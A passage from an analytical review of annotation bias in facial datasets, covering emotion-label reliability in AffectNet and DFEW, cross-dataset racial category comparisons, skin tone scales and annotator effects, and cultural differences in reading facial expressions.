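These 36,000 faces became the test set, which needed one label per face. When the two annotators disagreed, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the answer that matched the emotion in the search phrase, if either did. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, and for the rest they picked one of the two answers at random. About 28% of the test labels therefore came from a random choice, and a program that gave the other annotator's answer would be marked wrong. The search phrase is also a flawed tie-breaker, because a search engine finds a "furious" face largely by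 the words around it on a website, so the label depends partly on the opinion of whoever wrote the caption.

Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, had 13 people from Korea University label 800 AffectNet faces again, 100 from each of the eight categories. Of the 10,400 answers, 83.25% differed from the original label. The 16.75% that matched is not much higher than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight options. (The paper's discussion gives the match rate as only 13%, which doesn't fit its own count.) The participants chose "neutral" and "happy" far more often than the original annotators had, and relabelled many contemptuous faces as happy or neutral.

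The experiment can't show that this result reflects a difference between Denver and Seoul. A trained annotator had picked the 800 faces because they looked confusing, so they were bound to produce disagreement, and nobody in Denver labelled them again for comparison. Kim and Wallraven think the participants may have relied on an expectation that most faces in daily life are neutral or happy. The original annotators had also received a tutorial and three training sessions with feedback, while the Korean participants got a short introduction. The result is good evidence that AffectNet's hardest labels are unreliable, but weak evidence of a cultural difference.

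### The votes behind a label

Published majority labels, like those in FairFace, don't show which faces the original annotators disagreed about. An auditor who wants to know has to pay for new labels, and the new annotators may disagree about different faces.

Some makers of expression datasets have started to publish more than a single label per face. According to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), FER+ replaced the single labels of an older dataset, FER-2013, with the distribution of annotators' answers. *AffectNet+* (2024) gives eight probability scores per face, one for each expression. However, most of AffectNet's labelled faces had only one annotator each, so their scores have to be estimates and can't recover disagreement between annotators.

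DFEW contains 16,372 short video clips and includes all ten annotators' votes for each one. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, used these votes to study what a majority label hides. In about a quarter of the clips, no emotion got six or more votes. The standard tests use 11,697 clips, all of which have a majority, but the ten annotators were unanimous on only 3,114 of them.

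Pandey and colleagues then looked at the mistakes of models that predict the emotion in a clip. If six annotators see a neutral face and four see a sad one, a model that answers "sad" gets the same score as one that answers "angry", which nobody chose. On contested clips, 69% of one trained model's mistakes matched an answer that at least one annotator gave.

Some matches would happen anyway, because models often confuse the same emotions as people do. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of votes for it. After shuffling, only 41% matched. Even when nine annotators agreed and one dissented, the model's wrong answer matched the dissenter's in 45% of cases, compared with 26% after shuffling. The lone vote was therefore often more than a misclick, and reflected something in the clip that could lead both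 a person and a model to the same reading.

Pandey and colleagues recommend that dataset makers release the individual votes. They didn't examine the annotators' cultural backgrounds, and the votes alone would not be enough for an audit of cultural assumptions. If seven of ten annotators come from one country and three from another, and the two groups read an expression differently, the majority label will follow the larger group. The individual votes would show the seven-to-three split, but an auditor would also need to know each annotator's country to see that the split followed nationality.

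### Datasets that are no longer available

Auditors can't relabel a dataset without its pictures, which the makers sometimes withdraw. Until April 2019, Microsoft had advertised MS-Celeb-1M as the largest public collection of faces for training face recognition software. By June it had quietly deleted the dataset after criticism over privacy and ethics, according to *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* (Roberts, 2019). The people in the photographs had good reason to want it deleted, but an auditor who objects to the makers' three race categories can't get the official pictures to see how new annotators would sort the same faces.

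Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found a copy of the original dataset on a file-sharing site, along with several derived datasets, such as MS1M-ArcFace, that anyone could download. An auditor who used them would be spreading photographs that Microsoft had withdrawn, and would have no official copy to check them against. The derived datasets are a poor substitute because their makers may have removed pictures or changed labels, so relabelling them could measure the later team's decisions instead of the original annotators'.

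## Comparing racial categories across datasets

Several datasets have a category called "Black" or "Asian", but the datasets mostly contain different faces, so an auditor can't compare their labels directly. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a classifier on each dataset's labels and then had all the classifiers label the same faces.

### Four classifiers in place of annotators

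Khan and Fu used four datasets, the largest of which was FairFace. BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) has 25 photographs of each of 800 people, RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) draws on Microsoft's withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, and LAOFIW (Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild) has only 9,906 faces. All four cover White, Black, Asian and South Asian faces, though some call the last group "Indian". FairFace has seven categories, including separate ones for East Asian and Southeast Asian, which Khan and Fu merged. They used only 71,781 of FairFace's 108,501 images, so they evidently dropped the Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

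The comparison had four steps:

1. They rotated, scaled and cropped every picture so that the eyes were level and always in the same place.
2. For each dataset, they took a neural network that had already learnt to recognise objects from ImageNet and trained it on 80% of the faces to predict the racial label. They kept the other 20% for testing.
3. Each of the four trained networks, or classifiers, labelled faces from all four datasets.
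4. They checked how often each classifier matched the recorded labels and how often the classifiers matched one another.

Khan and Fu treat a classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the judgments of its dataset's annotators, since the classifier was trained on race labels from that dataset only. If the FairFace classifier labels a face White and the RFW classifier labels it South Asian, they count this as a difference between the two datasets' racial categories. They borrowed the idea from a 2011 study of object datasets by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros.

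All four classifiers got a clear majority of the faces in other datasets right, so the categories have a common core. But each did worse on average on the other datasets than on its own, and the drop was largest for BFW.

| Training dataset | People in it | Accuracy on its own faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 0.809 | 0.765 |
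| RFW | 11,400 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 0.857 | 0.810 |

These drops are weaker evidence about racial categories than they seem. Accuracy on other datasets rises with the number of people in the training set, as Khan and Fu also noticed, so the classifier trained on BFW may have done badly simply because 800 people are too few to learn from. The accuracy of the BFW and RFW classifiers on faces from their own datasets may also be too high. Both datasets have several pictures of each person, and Khan and Fu don't say whether they kept all of a person's pictures on the same side of the 80/20 split. If they didn't, the classifiers could get test faces right by recognising people they had already seen.

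Some datasets are also harder to classify than others. Classifiers trained on other datasets averaged 68% on FairFace's faces but 83% on RFW's. Conflicting definitions of race can't explain why the FairFace classifier did better on RFW (0.870) than on its own test faces, or why the LAOFIW classifier did better on both BFW and RFW than on its own test faces.

### Splitting each dataset in three

Classifiers might disagree because they had too little training data, so Khan and Fu ran a control. They split each dataset into three parts, with no person in more than one part, and trained a classifier on each part. The three classifiers then labelled the faces of another dataset, and Khan and Fu calculated Fleiss's kappa for the three sets of labels. If the original four classifiers disagreed only because each had seen too few faces, three classifiers each trained on a third of the data should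 disagree even more.

Classifiers trained on the same dataset mostly agreed with each other more than the original four, which were trained on different datasets. On RFW's faces, for example, the three FairFace classifiers had a kappa of 0.828 and the three BFW classifiers 0.774, compared with 0.727 for the original four. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain conflicting rules for assigning race.

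LAOFIW was the exception. Its three classifiers agreed with one another less than the original four did on every dataset Khan and Fu tested: 0.626 against 0.673 on BFW, 0.485 against 0.549 on FairFace, and 0.636 against 0.727 on RFW. Each was trained on only about 3,300 faces, so a shortage of data is a likely reason, though inconsistent labels in LAOFIW would have the same effect. The full LAOFIW classifier, also trained on a small dataset, was one of the original four and was in three of the six pairs used to calculate kappa. Some of the disagreement between datasets may therefore come from one poorly trained classifier.

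The control also shows how much of the disagreement does not come from differences in categories. On FairFace's faces, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset had an average kappa of 0.596, compared with 0.549 for the original four. Without the LAOFIW trio, the average rises only to 0.652, so about three-quarters of the gap between the original four and perfect agreement remains even when all the classifiers learn from the same labels. The same is true on the other three datasets. The fraction would probably be smaller with full-sized training sets.

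A more basic problem is that random thirds of a dataset have the same origin. The three RFW classifiers were all trained on celebrity pictures with similar lighting and the same populations missing, so they would tend to classify an unfamiliar face the same way even if RFW's annotators had no rule for such faces. The control rules out dataset size as the main cause of the disagreement, at least for the three larger datasets, but it can't separate the effect of different rules from that of different photographs.

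### Who the classifiers disagreed about

Khan and Fu then calculated kappa for each racial category and found that it was highest for Black faces and lowest for White ones. They suspected that the datasets contain many kinds of White people but only a narrow range of Black people. To test this, they collected 298 pictures of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups from distant places for each category.

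| Category | Average kappa across the four datasets | First ethnic group | Second ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian: 0.89 (46 faces) | Ethiopian: 0.58 (49 faces) |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean: 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino: 0.47 (32 faces) |
| South Asian | 0.645 | Bengali: 0.70 (47 faces) | Balochi: 0.35 (27 faces) |
| White | 0.615 | Icelandic: 0.94 (27 faces) | Sardinian: 0.49 (36 faces) |

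In all four categories the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other.

Khan and Fu also asked whether the classifiers disagreed more about some people than others. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so they could calculate the share of predictions that went to a person's most common category. Someone with 25 photographs gets 100 predictions from the four classifiers, and if 90 of them are "White", the score is 0.9. Every category had many people with high scores and many with low ones, which random errors would not produce. But a low score points to a difference between datasets only if the classifiers disagreed about the same picture. All four may instead have changed their answer from one picture to the next, perhaps because of the light.

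### How Khan and Fu must have calculated kappa

The kappa of 0.96 for Koreans is hard to explain with the usual formula, which estimates chance agreement from the answers about the group itself. Suppose the four classifiers labelled all 34 Koreans "Asian", except for one different answer on each of two faces. Then 97.1% of the pairs of answers match. But 134 of the 136 answers are "Asian", so chance agreement is also 97.1%, and kappa is about −0.01. The usual formula could give 0.96 only if all four classifiers had put the same fifth or more of the Koreans in some other category, which is implausible.

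Khan and Fu don't say which faces they used to estimate chance agreement. They probably used a broader set, such as all eight groups, or assumed 25% because there were four categories. With 25%, the example above gives (0.971 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.96.

If the chance term is the same for every group, kappa ranks the groups by how often the classifiers agreed, and it doesn't drop sharply just because nearly all the labels in a group are the same. With a chance term of 25%, the classifiers agreed on 97% of pairs for Koreans and 51% for Balochi people. For the groups with 27 to 36 faces and middling agreement, the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction, so the order of the Sardinian, Filipino and Balochi groups means little. The gap between Koreans and Filipinos is far too large to be due to sampling error.

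### Stereotype or something else

Khan and Fu take these gaps as evidence that the categories rest partly on stereotypes, and that Gambians fit the stereotype of a Black person reflected in the datasets while Ethiopians don't. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

Datasets with many American pictures may include hardly any East Africans, because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestors. Classifiers trained on these datasets would have seen few or no Ethiopians and would be guessing how to label them, even if no annotator had ever refused to call an Ethiopian Black. This would still be a cultural bias, but it would come from the choice of photographs, and better annotators wouldn't fix it.

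The category list could also be responsible. The Baloch live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, and none of the four categories covers people from the Middle East. A classifier still has to pick one for a man from eastern Iran, and it's not obvious that "South Asian" is a better answer than "White".

Khan and Fu gathered the pictures of the eight groups by hand from lists of public figures such as politicians and athletes, photographs of ethnic festivals, and the work of travel photographers. They don't report which groups came mostly from which source. Cropping removes most of the background, but not the light, the sharpness or the make-up. If many of the Icelanders were politicians in official portraits and many of the Baloch were villagers in the sun, part of the gap would come from differences in how they were photographed.

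I also find high agreement less suspicious than Khan and Fu do. They see no intrinsic reason why Black faces should be easier to classify than others, but dark skin is visible even in a small, blurred picture. They accept this kind of explanation for Icelanders, since blond hair is rare outside northern Europe.

A deeper problem is that the paper treats both low and high agreement between datasets as bad signs. Low agreement means that the datasets have conflicting categories, and high agreement may mean that they share a stereotype, so agreement alone can't count against the theory. It would have helped to check how annotators had labelled East Africans in the four datasets and to have people label the 298 faces. Without these checks, the paper firmly establishes only that classifiers trained on different datasets often disagree about how to label Filipinos, Sardinians or Baloch.

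Who a dataset includes in a racial category affects fairness measurements. If a company reduces its software's error rate for "Asian" faces on a dataset that contains mostly Koreans, Japanese and Chinese people, the published gap shrinks, but the software may be no more accurate for Filipinos. Khan and Fu point out that a dataset can have equal numbers of faces in each racial category and still leave out whole ethnic groups.

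### Human raters and generated faces

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used the FairFace project's classifier to count how often each race appeared in 56,000 pictures from eight image generators, programs that draw pictures from written prompts. On real photographs from the Chicago Face Database, the classifier did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on White, Black and Asian ones, so they merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into "Others".

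To see whether only the software had this difficulty, they asked 19 unpaid volunteers to label 300 generated faces each, 50 for each of six races. The volunteers chose one of the six races or "other" on first impression, and an answer was correct if it matched the race in the prompt. Their answers were correct for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

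Wei and colleagues also examined the list of numbers that the FairFace classifier computes for each face before it assigns a race. They averaged these numbers within each racial group, measured the distance between the averages of two groups, and divided it by the typical spread within the groups. The result was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs among White, Black and Asian faces, which are widely separated, but between 0.11 and 0.48 for pairs among Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces, which largely overlap.

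From this, Wei and colleagues argue that no classifier, however well designed, could be shown to tell the three groups apart from pictures alone. That goes too far, because the test counted the prompt as the correct answer, and a generator asked for a Middle Eastern man may draw someone who looks Indian to everyone. Wei and colleagues themselves noticed that two of the generators drew Indians who looked Latino. The high scores for Black and Asian faces may be inflated, since a generator that draws stereotypes makes the task easier.

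The researchers recruited only a few volunteers, through chains of acquaintances, which tends to produce similar people. Raters who had grown up in Mumbai or Bogotá might have done better on the faces that confused this group. The overlap inside the FairFace classifier isn't independent evidence either, because the same classifier had already struggled with these categories. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap holds for this software and these images and doesn't prove that the groups are inseparable in general.

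Still, the human raters and Khan and Fu's classifiers were both most consistent about Black faces, then Asian, then White. The results for Indian faces also suggest that a category's reliability depends on which other categories are available. Khan and Fu's classifiers could not mistake an Indian for a Latino or an Iranian because they lacked those options, which the human raters had.

Merging the difficult groups into "Others" makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting category is very broad. In the world population figures that Wei and colleagues use for comparison, it includes India and Latin America and accounts for roughly two in five people. They concede that the merger limits what they can say about groups that already face discrimination.

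### Whether to use racial categories at all

Some researchers think that fairness tests should not use racial categories like these. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes described the dilemma behind this view in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), before Khan and Fu's study. Software that ignores race will reproduce the inequalities in its data, because income, address and much else vary with race. Software that takes race into account treats a political classification as a natural property of people, which helps to preserve the classification.

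Two US Supreme Court rulings show how unstable racial classification has been. In 1922 the court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he wasn't Caucasian. In 1923 it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, because he wasn't white, even though he was Caucasian.

Benthall and Haynes propose using software to find the groups that a society actually separates. The software totals the characteristics of the people in each district of a city, including their appearance, social class and national origin, and finds the combination that differs most between districts. It then sorts individuals by that combination, and the resulting "race-like" groups replace racial categories in a fairness test. A second version uses social ties instead of addresses. Benthall and Haynes acknowledge that they had not built or tested either version.

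Benthall and Haynes's idea is of little use for face datasets, which contain neither addresses nor friendships. It also requires data on people's characteristics, and if software inferred their appearance from photographs, the labelling problem would return. The software might sort people mainly by income, though Benthall and Haynes would not necessarily object, because this could reveal a form of segregation that nobody had recognised.

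In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They argue that race is a social construction with real effects, and that police officers and employers who discriminate use the ordinary categories, not a statistical substitute. Groups that capture housing segregation may be irrelevant in a courtroom. People would also interpret the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic testing companies interpret their ancestry results as races despite scientists' warnings.

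Hanna and colleagues recommend treating race as several variables rather than one, and collecting more than one measure where possible. A person's race can mean the identity they feel, the box they tick on a form, the race others see in them, the race they think others see, or physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and each suits different questions. For example, the box ticked on a form is suitable for studying disease rates, while the race that strangers see at first glance is better for studying racial profiling.

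This distinction changes how we should read Khan and Fu's results. Annotators who label a stranger's photograph are recording the race they see, so two datasets can label an Ethiopian differently without either being wrong. Such labels are reasonable for testing whether software treats people differently according to how they look to others, but they are a poor substitute for self-reported race. The labels also depend on who assigns them, so dataset makers should say who the annotators were. Benthall and Haynes, despite their doubts, also ask that every racial label come with a record of who assigned it, when and under what circumstances.

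Few researchers provide such a record. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, found that researchers in algorithmic fairness rarely justify their choice of categories. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, defends the use of categories because nobody can find a racial gap without them, but wants developers to fill in a standard form about where the categories came from and how people were sorted into them. In Australia, for example, "Black" refers to Aboriginal people, so an American user who had only the label would misread a dataset from there. Mickel also notes that some American studies count Filipinos as Asian and others as Hispanic. Khan and Fu's classifiers disagreed about Filipinos too.

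The practical case for racial categories is strongest where people already suspect discrimination. According to Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022), some researchers and advocates want companies to infer customers' race to detect discrimination. Others object that the guesses are inaccurate and that companies might make small technical adjustments instead of the bigger changes they need.

In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning researchers should drop racial categories. They say the usual lists are American, make little sense in Europe, where such categories are uncommon, and erase people of mixed race. They want researchers to measure the traits that lead to discrimination in a given place, such as skin tone, language or nationality, and to choose those traits with the people affected. This would suit a test of face recognition, where skin tone may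 matter more than ancestry, but it would make comparisons between countries harder because each would have its own list of traits.

Nuria Oliver co-wrote that paper and the 2026 study of generated faces, which uses four racial categories. Wei and colleagues describe these categories as a measuring device, not a claim about natural human types. One of their main findings is that young Black women make up 1.3% of the generated faces on average, whereas about 5.3% would match the world's population. They could perhaps have made the same point about dark-skinned women, but they would still have needed a category of that kind.

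## Experiments that change the annotator or the task

The relabelling of AffectNet in Korea changed the annotators and their training at the same time, so it couldn't show which of the two mattered. Other researchers have avoided this problem by changing one condition at a time.

The experiments show that annotators' skin tone labels depend on the layout of the task and on where the annotators live. This weakens a common reason for labelling skin tone instead of race, which is that societies draw racial boundaries differently, whereas anyone can see a colour.

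### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to predict how patients would react to ultraviolet treatment. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) recount its history in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Fitzpatrick started with four types, judged from skin, hair, eyes and past sunburns, and later added types V and VI to cover people of Asian, Indian and African descent. Type I is defined as "Burns easily, never tans" and type VI as "Never burns, tans profusely", so neither definition mentions a colour. In one ethnically diverse group, only 42% of participants fitted any of the standard definitions.

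The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten colours. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist and one of Schumann's co-authors, designed it to cover the range of skin tones in the Americas. Ten is a compromise, since a finer scale records more differences but makes neighbouring shades harder for annotators to tell apart. An older chart by Felix von Luschan has 36 colours.

### Changing the scale, its order and the picture

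In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) examined how computer vision researchers use such scales, and found 50 papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the procedure, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people had each tone. Of the other 41, ten didn't describe the procedure, eight didn't name the scale and seven didn't make clear who the annotators were. One team found that everyone in its dataset had the third Fitzpatrick type, but didn't change the dataset.

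Four papers used racial terms as skin tone values, so their skin tone labels recorded race. One used "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", another used "Black", "South Asian", "Northern Asian" and "White", and a third included "Asian-skin".

Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment on three choices that most of these teams had made without testing them: the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), the order of its colours (light to dark or dark to light), and the pictures (faces or skin conditions, the latter mostly without a face). Each of the 165 participants worked on one of the eight combinations and saw six pictures. For each picture, they marked a range on a slider above the scale's colours, from the lightest to the darkest tone that seemed right. All the participants were in the US. Mechanical Turk supplied 153 of them, 84% of whom were White, and the team recruited the other 12 separately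 to make the group less White.

Asking annotators for a range distinguishes disagreement between them from uncertainty that they share. Narrow ranges in different places show that the annotators are each sure of their answer but disagree, while the same wide range from all of them shows that they agree but are unsure.

Only the type of picture had a significant effect on agreement between annotators. They agreed more about faces than about skin conditions (p = 0.0015 for one end of the range and 0.0029 for the other, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of picture had no effect). Annotators may have agreed more because a face gives them more to go on, which would be good news, or because they picked a tone they associate with the person's apparent race. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these explanations. The two sets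 of pictures also differed in other ways, and some participants found the diseased skin unsettling.

Each annotator was generally more certain, giving a narrower range, when the scale began with the darkest colour (p = 0.029). Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unusual order made people think harder, or that it suited a mostly light-skinned group who had to mark the lower end first. Few dataset makers would think to report the order of the scale.

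The choice between the two scales had no significant effect of its own, although uncertainty about faces did differ between them (p = 0.024). The test was also mild, because participants could stop the slider anywhere instead of choosing one of six types or ten tones. The scales should differ most when participants have to make that choice.

The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect either. They tended slightly to choose tones closer to their own, but this explained at most 10% of the variation. The FACET team had expected such an effect, and Barrett and colleagues can't rule it out, because only about 11 of their 165 participants were Black and few rated their own skin as dark.

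### Changing the country

Schumann and colleagues varied where the annotators lived. They used 1,515 pictures, taken in good and bad light, of 19 models whose skin tones together span the Monk scale. Monk assigned each model a tone, which the team treated as the intended answer.

They began with ten portrait photographers, five in India and five in the US. They had also considered dermatologists, but in a pilot some tried to work out the colour of the skin under people's clothes, as they would in a clinic. The photographers labelled one well-lit and one badly lit picture of each of 18 models. In a blog post, Schumann and Olanubi (2023) illustrate the result with one model, whom the Indian photographers placed between tones 3 and 5, the American ones between 5 and 7, and Monk at 6.

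This example is less impressive in context, because the two groups differed significantly on only three of the 36 pictures, and two of those showed this same model. One or two such results would be expected by chance in 36 tests. In the published test statistics, the Americans tended to choose darker tones than the Indians in 15 of 18 comparisons for models whom Monk placed at tones 2 to 5, but lighter ones in nine of ten comparisons for tones 8 to 10. These results don't suggest that Indians generally see skin as lighter. The Americans stayed closer to the middle of the scale, though this may only reflect the habits of ten people.

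In the main experiment, five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled every picture. Annotators within each country were consistent, with an intraclass correlation between 0.86 and 0.94. This measure compares the differences between the people pictured with the differences between annotators, and is 1 when annotators agree perfectly.

Even so, labels differed systematically by the annotator's country. The test statistic, Pillai's trace, was 1.97, and with five countries it can range from 0 (no relation between label and country) to 4. This is a large effect, but the statistic combines the labels for all the models, so it can't be converted into a number of tones.

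Schumann and colleagues don't report the average gap between countries, but the medians of any two countries must be less than two tones apart on average, because each country's median label was on average less than one tone away from Monk's. For all five countries together, the median was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 models.

The team repeated the test on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large public collection of photographs. The countries again differed significantly, but the reported statistic was only 0.0766. Schumann and colleagues don't say whether it is on the same scale as the 1.97. With so many faces, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

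They recommend ten annotators per picture, two from each of at least five regions, instead of the usual three. For well-lit pictures, one per region is probably enough. They based these numbers on the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability R of the average of k annotators from the reliability r of a single one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The lowest value of r within any country was 0.82, for badly lit pictures. At that value, three annotators from one country would reach a reliability of 0.93, and ten would reach 0.98. But ten annotators from one country would still share any tendency common to that country. The case for using ten annotators therefore depends more on drawing them from five regions than on their number.

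Schumann and colleagues also suggest hiring annotators from the region where the software will be used, which is somewhat at odds with their first recommendation, to take the median of five regions. The median makes sense if regional differences are errors that cancel out. But if each region has its own valid way of seeing skin, which would justify hiring locally, the global median may not match anyone's view.

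### How both results can hold

Barrett and colleagues found no clear effect of an annotator's own skin tone, and Schumann and colleagues found an effect of country. These findings are compatible because people with different skin tones can grow up among the same faces. A light-skinned and a dark-skinned American may have learnt much the same idea of what counts as dark, while a Hungarian and a Ghanaian may not have. All of Barrett and colleagues' participants lived in the US, so the study couldn't test the effect of country. Schumann and colleagues recorded no personal details beyond region, to protect the annotators' privacy, so they can't tell whether skin tone mattered within a country.

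Barrett and colleagues also collected far less data, about 1,000 ranges compared with up to 38,000 labels for Schumann's 19 models. A modest effect that was obvious in the larger experiment could easily have gone unnoticed in the smaller one.

### Ten tones and one main annotator

Following this advice is expensive. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on crowdsourced labels. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper method in *Skin Tone in the Wild*. They gathered 42,313 pictures of 3,564 people from existing collections, including CelebA and FairFace, and each person received a Monk tone from one annotator. Annotators had a ten-page protocol with instructions not to infer the tone from a person's race or from the lighting.

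Two more annotators labelled 1,000 of these people, 100 for each tone. On average, the annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Random choices would match exactly 10% of the time and come within one tone 28% of the time.

Matias and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.935. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can treat a near miss as partial agreement. The value is so high partly because the 1,000 people were spread evenly over the scale, and hardly anyone confuses tone 2 with tone 9. An auditor can probably rely on these labels to compare the lightest faces with the darkest, but a count of people with tone 6 rather than tone 7 would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

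Any habit of the main annotator also affects labels throughout the dataset. The team works in Brazil but doesn't say where the annotators grew up, so users can't check for the kind of regional difference that Schumann and colleagues found.

### Guessing incomes from portraits

Unlike skin colour, income isn't visible in a portrait. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess income from portraits, because some employers in Europe see a photograph of each applicant.

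Ninety-eight people living in 21 countries took part, seven men and seven women from each of the seven groups in FairFace. The 56 portraits came from FairFace and showed people labelled as 27 to 40 years old, all with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. Each participant saw 14 portraits, one man and one woman from each group, and estimated each person's income on a slider from low to high. They also rated each person's warmth, competence, status and competitiveness, the four qualities in a standard psychological model of stereotypes.

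Estimated income correlated with status (0.77), competence (0.54) and competitiveness (0.43), but hardly at all with warmth (0.05). The link with status is unsurprising, since people who guess that someone is rich usually guess that they are respected too.

Next, the team tested whether the answers depended on the ethnicity of the person pictured, the ethnicity of the labeller, or the combination of the two. The table shows effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

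| Judgement | Ethnicity of the person pictured | Ethnicity of the labeller | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.35* | 0.06 | 0.14* |
| Status | 0.31* | 0.22* | 0.12* |
| Competitiveness | 0.26* | 0.15* | 0.11* |
| Competence | 0.11* | 0.04 | 0.10* |
| Warmth | 0.04* | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The effects in the last two columns are smaller than they look. With seven groups and only 98 participants, partial eta squared would be about 0.06 in both columns even if the factor had no effect. The labeller's ethnicity therefore made no detectable difference to the income estimates overall, but it clearly affected the status ratings. The combination had a real but fairly small effect on the income estimates, so labellers from different groups ranked the portraits somewhat differently.

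Chance would produce values of only about 0.01 in the first column, so the ethnicity of the person pictured mattered a great deal. But there were only eight portraits for each ethnicity, and some may have shown better-dressed people. The labeller's sex had no significant effect on any judgement, and the sex of the person pictured affected only warmth (0.09).

Haliburton and colleagues point out that recruiting more diverse labellers won't remove a stereotype about who earns well if most groups share it, though they still recommend diverse labellers. They decided not to analyse which groups rated which others higher or lower. This avoids passing judgement on particular groups, but an auditor who suspects that a dataset undervalues some faces can't tell from the paper which ones to check.

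### Expressions seen by Europeans and East Asians

Many expression datasets use Paul Ekman's six emotions, a list based on the theory that people everywhere express and recognise these emotions in the same way. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) describes the classic evidence. Researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show, for example, how they would look if their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans.

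Rachael Jack and colleagues at the University of Glasgow studied what people expect emotions to look like, without choosing the expressions in advance. For *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012), they showed 15 European and 15 Chinese participants animated faces with varying combinations of muscle movements and asked which emotion, if any, each face showed. In this method, called reverse correlation, a raised upper lip counts as part of someone's idea of disgust if it appears unusually often in the faces they call disgusted.

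According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the six emotions corresponded to six distinct sets of movements for the Europeans, while the Chinese participants' sets were less consistent and partly overlapped. Europeans relied more on the mouth and lower face, and Chinese participants more on the eyes. The abstract, reprinted in MindBlog's *Universality of facial expressions of emotion challenged* (2012), adds that the "Easterners" expressed the strength of an emotion through distinctive eye movements. The overlap fits the JAFFE results, in which Japanese raters often saw surprise or disgust in faces posed as fear.

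For a dataset of facial expressions, this would mean that the category list is the cultural assumption. An annotator in Chengdu who has to choose among six words might give unstable answers because the words group expressions in an unfamiliar way. More training might make the answers agree, but only by teaching the annotator that grouping.

However, the experiment measured what 30 people expected to see, not the expressions people make or how well they recognise them in others. Fifteen Chinese participants are also a small basis for claims about "Easterners". The New Guinea results contradict the further claim in the University of Glasgow's press release, *Darwin was wrong* (2012), that the expressions used as a standard in earlier research were recognised only in Western culture.

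The main reply was Sauter and Eisner's (2013) *Commonalities outweigh differences in the communication of emotions across human cultures*, a one-page letter to the journal that had published the experiment. As the title indicates, they accept that cultures differ, and the dispute is largely about how much. People in two countries can have somewhat different ideas of a typical angry face and still recognise anger in most of the same faces.

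Larger studies have since supported parts of both positions. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* compared six countries and four languages and found 28 kinds of expression with a distinct meaning in at least one country. Twelve, including anger, disgust, fear and sadness, had matching meanings in all six countries. Another four had similar meanings, such as "love" in some countries and "romance" in others, and five more followed the same pattern everywhere but weren't statistically significant in Ethiopia.

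*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 reactions to videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. People who reported similar feelings made similar facial movements, but many of these movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions. Annotators have to decide how strong a smile must be to count as "happy", so two groups could agree about what a smile means and still label faint smiles differently.

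Judgements about a person may vary more than judgements about their emotion. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* contrasts Western societies, where people associate broad smiles with attractiveness and competence, with Eastern ones, where such smiles may suggest naivety. CelebA doesn't fit this contrast neatly, since its annotators were reportedly Chinese, yet smiling was associated with "Attractive" for women, though not for men.

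### Disagreement within one university

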